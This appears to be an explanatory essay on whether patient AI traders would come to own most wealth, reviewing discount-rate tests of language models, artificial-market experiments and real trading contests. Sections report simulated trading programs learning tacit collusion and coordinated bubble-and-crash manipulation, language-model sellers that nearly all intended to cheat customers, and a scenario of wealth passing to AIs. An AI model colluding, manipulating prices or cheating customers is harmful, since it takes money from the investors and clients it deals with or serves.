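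Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued in reply to Trammell and Patel that capital would probably pass to AIs even without a collapse, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that existing owners fail to buy in time, and AIs would know more about these than people do. Suppose people start out owning everything, everyone reinvests all their income, and AIs keep 1 per cent of the return on human-owned capital. Since AIs take a fraction of the return, people's share of wealth falls faster when returns are higher. At a 5 per cent return, people would still own half of everything after nearly 1,400 years. At a 50 per cent return, their share would fall to half in about 139 years, or in about 14 years if AIs kept 10 per cent of that return.

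Christiano considered such losses in 2014 and thought they would cancel out. A gain that one owner loses goes to another party, which in an automated economy would be a machine. An investor with 1 per cent of all resources would also own about 1 per cent of those machines, so it would get back about as much as it lost. This works only if the machines' gains go to their owners. Christiano worried that influence might pass to machines with alien values during the transition.

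People might also lose the political power to defend their property. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep a say in government because they would still be able to cause great damage, even if the economy no longer needed their work. Kulveit doubts this. He argues that biological weapons mainly threaten humans, so a state that ran mostly on machines would have less to fear from them, and that governments might see a dangerous population as something to control. Neither side has much evidence, since no society has yet been able to do without human workers, soldiers and officials.

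## Tests of how patient AI models are

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that AI traders would be patient. Researchers have begun to check this by giving language models the patience tests that psychologists give people, and by studying how models save and bet.

### Money now or more money later

The usual test offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. After enough of these questions, a psychologist can estimate how fast money loses value for someone as the wait gets longer. The usual formula is

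value today = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × days of delay).

The Kirby test, which psychologists have used to study addiction, consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Psychologists use the answers to estimate *k*, the rate at which a person discounts delayed rewards. A patient person has a low *k*. Anyone who takes $31 today over $85 in a week has a *k* above about 0.25 per day.

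Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave the Kirby test to Claude, Gemini and two small open Qwen models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). They also had the Qwen models answer as a heroin patient. The figures for humans in the table come from an earlier study by Kirby and colleagues.

| Who answered | *k* | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
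| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | $89 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

The models look much more patient than people, and the assigned role raised their *k* by about 60 per cent. But these numbers cannot be used directly in the survival index. By the same formula, $100 in a year is worth $63 to Claude and $17 to the control group, which would mean discount factors of 0.63 and 0.17. The impatient households in earlier examples had a discount factor of 0.96. Hardly anyone with a discount factor of 0.17 would save for retirement, so the test must be measuring something besides the patience that governs saving.

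The low scores also depended on how the models were tested. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the later sum in each question until the model switched its answer. For Qwen3-4B, the switching points gave an average *k* of 0.076, about 30 times its score on the standard test. When it reasoned step by step, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. Qwen3-8B, reasoning as a heroin patient, made the opposite mistake. It chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, because waiting might help with "impulse control". The researchers ran this search only on the two small models, so Claude and Gemini may be more consistent.

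### An interest rate for each model

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 larger models. They told each model it was "making a choice for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later sum ran from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted the model's choices.

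They also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if a single interest rate explains all the model's choices and lower the more choices it fails to explain. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Overall rate | One month | One year | Five years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
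| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest discount rate of the 16 models, at 3.8 per cent. Taken literally, that rate is equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.96, so the most patient model would only be as patient as the impatient households in the earlier examples. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have a discount factor of 0.89.

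The rates may not measure how patient the models are. An investor who can earn 5 per cent a year in a safe account should prefer $100 now to $104 in a year, because she can deposit the $100 and have $105 by then. This is true even if she plans to leave the money there for fifty years. Her choice depends on what money can earn and has little to do with how soon she wants to spend it. Fourteen of the 16 models had rates between 3.8 and 7.5 per cent, which is roughly what a financial adviser might expect a client's savings to earn, so they may have been applying a rate of that kind.

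In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave other reasons for choosing $100 now over $105 in a month: the user might need the cash, might never get the later payment, and would have to keep track of it for the sake of $5. These are sensible worries about a stranger's finances, but they would hardly apply to an investment fund.

A second experiment by Fish and colleagues is more useful for predicting what an AI trader would do. They told 15 models which interest rate the user wanted, from 1 to 20 per cent, and used sums close to the point where the right answer changes. The models chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time. So a model's own rate is only a default, which an owner can replace with a one-sentence instruction.

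### How far prompts move the answers

Irrelevant details had little effect in *EconEvals*. When Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names, the choice of model still explained 98 per cent of the variation in rates. They caution that the rates might not carry over to other settings.

Prompts that bear on the decision have more effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts, and called the difference the "Manipulability of Time Orientation". Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the user's identity or location. Models that handled the task correctly also leaned towards the future when deciding for themselves as AIs. An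 owner could therefore make an AI trader patient or impatient fairly easily.

Some models may have no stable preference to change. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered open models choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to six months. A consistent chooser should want a bigger premium for a longer wait. Only Qwen3-8B clearly showed this pattern. Most of the models did not, and Qwen3-4B accepted smaller premiums for longer waits.

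These were mostly small models, and the high reliability scores in *EconEvals* suggest that the problem fades as models improve. A deadline test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues also supports this. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the sum that would arrive in time. One version of Qwen3-4B did so half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. Anyone running a fund on a model like that would have to set its saving rule outside the model.

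### Saving over a lifetime

Deciding how much to save each year for decades is very different from choosing between two payments. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing such long-term decisions in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked about 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people's working lives and retirements, with realistic wages, job losses, taxes and market returns. Each year, a simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a prompt written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures updated, and followed the advice.

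Nearly all the simulated people who followed the AI model had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents had little at any age. A standard economic model would need an unusually high discount factor to produce the same behaviour. The simulated people also spent too little of their savings in retirement, and cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough cash to avoid doing so. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar results.

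Part of this apparent patience comes from rules of thumb, as GPT-5.2 often recommended round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules. A retiree who withdraws 4 per cent a year from savings that earn 4 per cent will die with her savings intact, and an economist who saw only her accounts would conclude that she cared a great deal about the distant future. The advice also varied with the prompt. A detailed prompt that mentioned life-cycle planning led to smoother spending, and average wealth at 60 was about 5 per cent higher with prompts from men, from people who knew more about finance, or from people who had already used AI for financial guidance.

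If households followed such advice and saved more, the share of wealth held by patient AI funds could grow more slowly. The study does not measure how many people would save more on a chatbot's advice.

### Sizing repeated bets

Patience is of little use to a trader who bets too much and goes broke. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models size their bets over a whole season of English football. The models got decades of match data, built their own forecasting programs and bet at real bookmakers' odds on about 120 match days. Each day's score was the change in the logarithm of the model's wealth, which the Kelly rule maximises.

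Every model lost money on average over five attempts at the season. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent, several models went broke in at least one attempt, and only 3 of 25 attempts ended in profit. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3 per cent, which made it hard to profit. But the models could easily have avoided large losses. They had to bet every match day but could stake as little as a penny, which would have put only £1.20 of their initial £220 at risk. A bettor that realised it had no edge and staked the minimum would have beaten every model's average result.

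Overconfidence is especially costly for a Kelly bettor. Suppose an AI can bet at even odds on an event with a true probability of 52 per cent, but estimates the probability at 60 per cent. It has a real edge, but it stakes 20 per cent of its wealth on each bet when the right stake is 4 per cent. After 52 wins and 48 losses, its $100 has become $29. With the right stake it would have had $108. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found this problem when it applied the Kelly rule to AI forecasts. The rule sets stakes as if all of a model's disagreement with the market were a true edge, and for many models the simulated returns fell to −100 per cent.

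Professional gamblers have a remedy for overconfidence. Bill Benter, who bet on horse races in Hong Kong, mixed his own probabilities with the public's and staked only a fraction of the amount given by the Kelly rule, as Grady and colleagues recount. If the overconfident AI staked a quarter of the amount it calculated to be best, it would also end up with about $108.

Models that choose their own stakes do not reliably show such discipline. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), all six models went bankrupt more often when they could bet between $5 and $100 than when every bet was $10. Larger stakes may explain part of this, but the models also increased the fraction of their balance that they bet, by 58 per cent after a loss and 28 per cent after a win. A Kelly bettor facing unchanged odds would keep that fraction the same. In a play-money contest described in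 *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), Qwen 3 Max Thinking mostly bet like a Kelly bettor, betting heavily when it had a large edge, but it began its second run by betting the minimum on every question. Grok 4 Expert and Mistral Large 2 were more erratic.

These failures suggest that a model that forecasts well may still bet badly. They do not rule out a successful AI trader, because a fund can put bet sizing in a separate program with fixed limits.

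### Who sets a deployed trader's patience

None of these tests measures the discount factor of an actual AI fund, which depends on the fund's payout rule and its owners' withdrawals. The fund's mandate can also impose a deadline. For example, a model managing a deposit for a house that the client plans to buy in three years should have the money ready by then, however patient the model is by default.

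A model's own tendencies matter when its instructions leave room for judgement, as when a client tells it to pay out whatever seems sensible and then rarely checks. The best available evidence on such cases is the lifetime simulation, in which GPT-5.2 erred towards leaving money invested. If many clients gave such loose instructions, AIs could manage wealth more patiently than its owners intended.

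Reinforcement learning also uses a discount factor, which is easy to confuse with the owner's patience. Developers train a program by rewarding good results, and they often give less weight to later rewards, commonly by multiplying a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. If each step is a trading day, a reward 250 days away counts for only 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. An investor with logarithmic utility who discounted consumption that steeply would spend about 92 per cent of her wealth every year.

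But the program does not spend anything. If its daily reward is the growth in the logarithm of the fund's wealth, as in *KellyBench*, the discount factor used in training may not change its bets. The fraction it stakes today affects today's growth but, as long as the fund is too small to move prices, does not limit the fraction it can stake tomorrow. The training discount matters when today's trades affect later opportunities. A program that heavily discounts later rewards might sell a large holding all at once and push the price down, when it could have got more by selling over a week. This would lower the fund's returns without making its owners less patient. If they never withdrew anything and the fund had no running costs, the fund's discount factor in the theory of market selection would be 1, even if the program's training discount was 0.99 a day.

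## Experiments with AI agents in artificial markets

In an artificial market, researchers decide what each AI agent knows and watch which agents end up with the money. They can also run the same market many times, which helps separate skill from luck. Most of these experiments last only a few dozen rounds.

### Three agents with unequal information

Cheng Qian, an independent researcher, tested market selection on AI agents in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*. Three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, bet against each other for 40 rounds. In each round a computer drew three random bits, which made eight equally likely outcomes, and every agent received a reading of the same bit. One agent's reading was always right, another's was wrong 10 per cent of the time and the third's 25 per cent. The agents divided their money among the eight outcomes,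 and those who had bet on the actual outcome shared the whole pool in proportion to their bets on it.

Qian ran this market five times. The agent with the perfect reading ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth every time.

Theory predicts a result this lopsided. If both agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, and one has a perfect reading while the other's is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the gap between their growth rates averages 0.325 per round. The five-point forecasting error in the rain market produced a gap of only 0.005, so 40 rounds of Qian's market separate the agents' wealth as much as about 2,600 rounds of the rain market.

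In a separate test, agents gave probabilities instead of placing bets. Qian used their answers to calculate how much information each agent had, measured by relative entropy, and how fast its wealth would grow if it bet in proportion to those probabilities. For every pair of agents, the difference in growth matched the difference in information to within 0.046 per round, just inside the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set in advance. The two differences are equal by definition if agents follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the test mainly shows that Claude can turn a simple signal into roughly correct probabilities. A deviation of 0.046 is about nine times the growth gap in the rain market, so the test is too coarse to reveal much about small advantages.

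The agents did worse when they had to combine several noisy signals. Qian showed one agent readings of all three bits, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its probabilities captured only 58 per cent of the available information. Real traders have to combine far more signals, which are usually much less reliable.

One of Qian's predictions failed. In another market, two of the three agents received identical, error-free readings, so they should have stayed equally rich. They did in two runs, but in two others the richer agent finished with 75 per cent of the pair's money in one and 62.5 per cent in the other. The fifth run broke down before the end.

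Qian attributes the twins' unequal wealth to all-in betting. A model's answers vary slightly from one attempt to the next, so an agent that stakes everything can lose it all in the one round when its bet differs from its twin's. Qian writes that the unlucky twin was eliminated, but the poorer twin's final share was at least a quarter of the money.

The run that broke down is better evidence of bad bet sizing. It stopped because nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred. An agent that knows one of the three bits can narrow the eight outcomes to four. Under the Kelly rule, it would bet a quarter of its money on each, so it would always hold a winning bet. Every agent that still had money in that round must have bet nothing on a possible outcome.

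The same habit may have exaggerated the result of the first market. An agent that stakes everything on a reading that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting 40 rounds. The agents with worse readings may therefore have lost partly because they bet recklessly, and Qian's results do not show how much this contributed.

The market was also much simpler than a real one. All the agents ran on the same model, paid no fees and faced no newcomers. They could not choose how much to save, so the experiment did not test patience.

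In the second half of the study, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions that paid different amounts. They crowded together in all 72 runs. When two positions were about equally attractive, chance determined which one the crowd chose. In one such setting, seven of eight runs ended at or near one position and the eighth ended near the other. If funds that run on the same model also make similar choices, none of them will gain on the others. The experiment is weak evidence about markets, though, because Qian paid the agents a bonus for standing next to each other, whereas traders who crowd into the same bet usually reduce their own profits.

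### Bankruptcy and copying

Qian's agents kept the same instructions throughout, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let the instructions evolve in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of those of a highly profitable agent.

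One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token, or word fragment, they produced. In a third, used for comparison, no money changed hands and the researchers replaced agents at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
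|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none could have been trying to adapt. Their success or failure was unplanned, like that of Alchian's travellers. The rewording itself may have caused some of the improvement in the first market, because accuracy also rose without selection, though not by a statistically significant amount.

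Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that worked through the sums used more tokens and went bankrupt sooner. Even at the end, the average agent spent 160 units to earn 100, so most were still heading for bankruptcy. An AI trader that thinks harder also pays for more computing, and if this costs more than the trader gains from better forecasts, selection can favour a cheaper and less accurate trader.

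Copying can also make one strategy dominant without making any single trader rich. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the agents at the end had instructions descended from one founder's. If investment firms copied a successful AI in this way, its methods would spread quickly, but its original owner would lose the advantage.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) used bankruptcy and copying to build better teams of agents. Their agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its step earns. Suppose a planning agent wins the first step with a bid of 2, and a calculating agent wins the second with a bid of 3 and solves the problem for a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, so it gains 1. The calculator gains 7. Agents that repeatedly contribute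 to solutions get rich, and the system creates modified copies of them.

On a set of mathematics problems, a team of small Llama agents improved from 16 to 57 per cent correct in its best run, but averaged only 44 per cent over several runs. A single agent that used the same model and worked without restrictions scored 52 per cent. On questions about company filings, another team improved from 45 to 60 per cent, and the best alternative system scored 50 per cent.

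These gains show that selection by profit can find useful agents even if nobody judges them individually, but not that rich agents take over a market. Qi and colleagues fix each agent's bid when they create it, so a rich agent has no more influence over the next step than a poor one with the same bid. In a financial market, by contrast, a trader that has won money can place larger bets.

### How well language models trade

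Language models can be poor traders even when they know what an item is worth to them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. It had 11 buyers, each with a maximum price, and 11 sellers, each with a minimum price. If everybody who could profitably trade at a common price did so, they would make six trades at $2. The traders didn't know this, but Smith's got close to it within a few rounds.

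The AI agents did worse. In the table, price spread is how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage of $2. The last column gives the total profit of buyers and sellers as a share of the maximum possible.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Share of possible profit, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
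| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time and waited for someone else to give in, so many rounds ended before they had traded. When one side of the market had made the first offer, the first agent to reply from the other side nearly always offered the worst price it would accept. For example, a buyer willing to pay up to $3 would open by offering $3. A human rival who noticed this could take nearly all the profit from the trade.

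The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to compare model sizes. Agents also started every round afresh, so a bad trader lost profits but could keep trading. A fund could avoid the penny-by-penny haggling by letting the model choose what to buy and having ordinary trading software place the orders.

Mistakes about prices are more serious for an investor. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), agents traded a share that was always worth 14 units, and they were told this in their instructions. Each market had 20 copies of one model and lasted 20 rounds. Prices stayed almost exactly at 14 with DeepSeek V3, but were typically about 5 units away with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 10 units away with GPT-4o mini.

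Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that they shared several habits with human investors. The agents expected recent price rises to continue. They were also about 4 percentage points more likely to sell if the share was worth more than they had paid for it, although the purchase price didn't affect its value. During bubbles, many wrote that the share was overpriced but that they planned to sell it to someone else for more.

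A better trader, AI or human, can profit from such mistakes. They do not show that people would outperform AI traders, since human traders also produce bubbles in experiments like this one, and Ouyang and Sui cite a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues in which language models traded more rationally than people did. The habits seem fairly easy to change. Prices stayed closer to the share's true value when the instructions warned agents against chasing trends, and newer versions of a model sometimes behaved quite differently. Llama 3.1 produced one of the two largest bubbles, whereas Llama 3.3 produced almost none.

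The wealth of identical agents also diverged in some of these markets. Copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each started with cash and shares worth 156 units, and their wealth typically came to differ from the average by about 19 units. Copies of a model have the same skill, so these differences came from chance variation in their decisions, as with Qian's twins. The DeepSeek V3 agents all stayed equally rich, as theory predicts for traders with the same beliefs.

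Business can also concentrate among a few sellers when they have no better information than their rivals. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which four sellers competed for four customers over 16 rounds. Like car mechanics, the sellers knew which service a customer needed, but the customer did not. All four sellers ran on GPT-5.1. In the basic version, sellers who had any customers in a round had three on average, compared with 1.5 in an earlier experiment with people.

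Nearly all the sellers intended to cheat, but the AI customers mostly looked for low prices and paid little attention to whether a seller had a reason to cheat them. Despite the concentration of customers, the AI sellers earned slightly less per round than human sellers because they charged less. Erlei and Meub measured where customers went, not who accumulated wealth. But if people let AI agents choose their fund managers in the same way, most savings could end up with whichever manager charged the least, even if that manager was neither accurate nor patient.

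### Profits from market power

An AI trader can also profit by influencing prices. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by $1. If each maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, each buys about 3,333 shares, the price rises by $6.67, and each earns about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500 shares, the price rises by $5 and each earns $12,500. The traders have the same information in both cases. The extra profit comes from the people who sell to them, who lose $25,000 in total instead of about $22,200.

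Holding back is hard to sustain, because each trader could earn about $14,100 by buying 3,750 shares while the other kept to 2,500. Human traders would normally need an agreement, which could break the law. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found that simple learning programs can collude without one in simulations. Their programs use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. A program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. The programs knew what an asset was worth, never communicated and had no instructions to cooperate.

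Collusion developed in two ways. One occurred when there was little random trading by others, so the programs could detect from an unusual price that one of them had traded too much. They all then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits and made it more profitable to keep trading cautiously. This form of collusion requires prices that reflect what informed traders are doing, but it also makes prices less informative.

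When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect cheating, but they still colluded because they learned badly. Suppose a program tries a large purchase just as others happen to be buying. The price jumps, the program loses money, and it rarely tries a large purchase again, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If it had been lucky instead, it would have repeated the purchase until its estimate of the profit became realistic. Programs that learn this way all become too cautious, and they profit because they all hold back. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity".

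This works only if the timid programs are equally naive, so a more sophisticated rival might break up the arrangement. Collusion that depends on detecting cheats also weakens as the number of informed traders grows. These results may not carry over to language models. Some researchers have treated high prices and one-cent undercutting among such models as signs of collusion. Struski and colleagues consider both ambiguous, because language models may not reach a competitive price even when they are not colluding, and they could be undercutting because they base their offers on the ones they can see.

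In later simulations, the programs could plan, meaning that they took into account how their trades today would affect prices later. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market that includes trend-followers, who buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes how planning programs learn to buy aggressively at the same time, which starts a bubble, and then to coordinate their selling, which causes a crash.

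For example, the programs might buy shares worth $100 each at an average price of $102, pushing the price up to $104. If trend-followers then drive it to $110, the programs can sell at an average of $108 as the price falls and make $6 a share, although the shares' value never changed. They profit from predicting how other investors will react, without knowing anything new about the company.

Planned collusion of this kind faces two obstacles. Once the bubble is large, each program has an incentive to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the programs have few ways to punish one that didn't cooperate. Dou reports that the programs overcome both obstacles when trend-following is strong, again without communicating. *Dissecting AI Trading* suggests that some of their victims could be other AIs, since the language models in it also predicted that price rises would continue.

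De Long and colleagues described part of this mechanism in 1990, when they showed that rational speculators may amplify the buying of trend-followers. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents. A single program can also learn to profit from its own effect on prices. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a learning program did this better than a conventional strategy that first had to estimate, from the same limited data, how trades move prices.

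These simulations measure trading profits, not shares of wealth. The programs of Dou and colleagues can trade as much after a loss as after a gain, so past success does not give them more influence over the market. In a real market, such profits would widen the gap in wealth growth between AI traders and everyone else, even if the AIs forecast no better than their rivals. The theorems on market selection mostly leave out this source of growth, because they assume traders take prices as given.

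### Testing patience and accuracy together

None of these experiments gives some agents better information and others a lower rate of spending, then follows their wealth for long enough to see which advantage matters more. A small change to Qian's market would test this. Suppose one agent's reading is wrong 35 per cent of the time and it spends 4 per cent of its wealth each round, while the other's reading is wrong 40 per cent of the time but it spends only 1 per cent. If both follow the Kelly rule, the first gains about 0.026 per round relative to the other from its better information and loses about 0.031 by spending more, so the more patient agent should slowly come to own most of the wealth.

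Forty rounds would be far too few to detect a growth gap of 0.005, because luck would change the agents' relative wealth much more than the gap would. Researchers would need about 19,000 rounds, in one long market or many shorter ones, for the expected gain to be twice the typical effect of luck. With two agents, that means about 38,000 calls to the model, which would cost roughly $120 at the average price Qian paid per call.

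A second version could let the agents choose how much to spend. It would also test whether they stay patient as they get richer or start to spend more, as the households in Lucas and Stokey's model do.

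## The record of AI traders and forecasters in real markets

AI systems have forecast real events alongside people for more than two years. Some have also traded with real money, though mostly for weeks rather than years.

### Forecasting contests

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and machines forecast the same events. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. On 20 August, bots were in first, fourth and fifth place, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

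Metaculus, the site that runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question in each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
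| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that it could easily have been luck. Metaculus calculates these scores from the logarithms of the teams' probabilities, so a lead in points shows roughly how much faster one team's money would have grown if the teams had bet against each other in proportion to their beliefs. With a 20-point lead, the professionals would have gone from 1 per cent of the money to half in about 23 questions. With a lead of 0.26 points, they would have needed nearly 1,800.

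Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The bots also varied a lot in quality, and a team of all 274 was about 12 points behind the professionals, so an investor would have had to know which bot to pick. On a different set of questions, AI had probably matched the best human forecasters by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

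### From forecasts to profits

A contest rewards forecasters for being more accurate than the other entrants, but a trader profits on average only if their forecast is more accurate than the market price. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. If most people in a contest say 60 per cent and an AI says 70, the AI can expect to beat them. But if a claim that pays $1 when the event happens costs 70 cents, the AI gains nothing on average by buying it, and loses if it pays a fee. Unlike a contest entrant, a trader also needs someone to take the other side.

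*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* compares 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models with the market prices at the time. Three of the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were slightly more accurate than the prices. In a simulation that placed larger bets where a model's forecast was further from the market price, they earned between 27 and 39 per cent of the money they staked. The simulation assumed that these bets would not move prices.

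With one set of instructions, GPT-5.5 also made money in the simulation, although it was no more accurate than the market. This can happen when a forecast is on the correct side of the market price but too extreme. If a claim that pays $1 costs 50 cents and has a 60 per cent chance of paying out, a forecaster who puts the chance at 90 per cent is less accurate than the market but still profits on average by buying.

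The researchers then gave $200 to Gemini 3 to bet on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade claims on future events. After 26 days and 236 trades, it had about $361, net of $26 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, its return would have been 24 per cent instead of 80. The test shows that an AI can make money after real fees, at least for a month and on a very small scale.

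Some people report much larger profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander describes meeting a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believed them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it. The $35 could not have kept growing at that rate, because after another seven months it would have become about $114 billion, far more than the people betting on Kalshi could lose.

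### Trading with real money

Ordinary investors can now connect AI to their own accounts, as customers of the German bank Scalable Capital do. The sums AI-run funds have disclosed are still small by the standards of financial markets. Numerai's $900 million is among the largest, but outside data scientists build many of the models the fund combines.

The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1. In October 2025 it gave each of six language models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures and let them borrow to make larger bets. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as testing whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. The contest ended on 3 November, after about two and a half weeks. The final balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in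 Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The models together lost about 30 per cent of their money. Qwen's gain is weak evidence of skill. Suppose six traders with no skill each run an account with a volatility of 100 per cent a year, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bets with borrowed money. If their luck is independent, the best of the six would be up about 27 per cent on average after 17 days, before fees. The four large losses are harder to explain by bad luck at that volatility, which suggests that some models made even riskier bets or paid a lot in fees.

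A second round, season 1.5, began on 19 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. This time the models traded American shares. An unreleased version of Grok came first, with an average gain of about 12 per cent, although an earlier version had lost more than half its money in the previous contest. People could bet on the result in a market listed by Struct, which paid out on the model with the highest account value at the end. In such a ranking, a trader with no edge who borrows heavily is more likely to finish first or last than one who spreads its money carefully.

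Even a consistently skilful trader would need decades to show its skill through returns alone. If a fund beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, it takes about 41 years for its expected total lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,505 accounts that users funded with the cryptocurrency ether. For 21 days in February and March 2026, a Qwen model traded each account in a market for 12 "memecoins", tokens with little purpose besides speculation. Only 16 per cent of the accounts made a profit, and the typical account lost about half its value. Losses were uneven, so owners together still withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had deposited.

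Each purchase or sale in this market cost 2.3 per cent, so an agent that moved its whole balance in and out of a token 15 times would have lost half of it to fees alone. The agents also tended to make the same trades at the same time. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

Barton and colleagues built these agents themselves, which makes the agents' poor results more believable. Their later agents, which mostly traded with pretend money at live prices, did no better. In one week of August, 15 per cent of these later agents were in profit, compared with 53 per cent of a sample of human traders. The human traders came from a leaderboard, so they may have been better than average.

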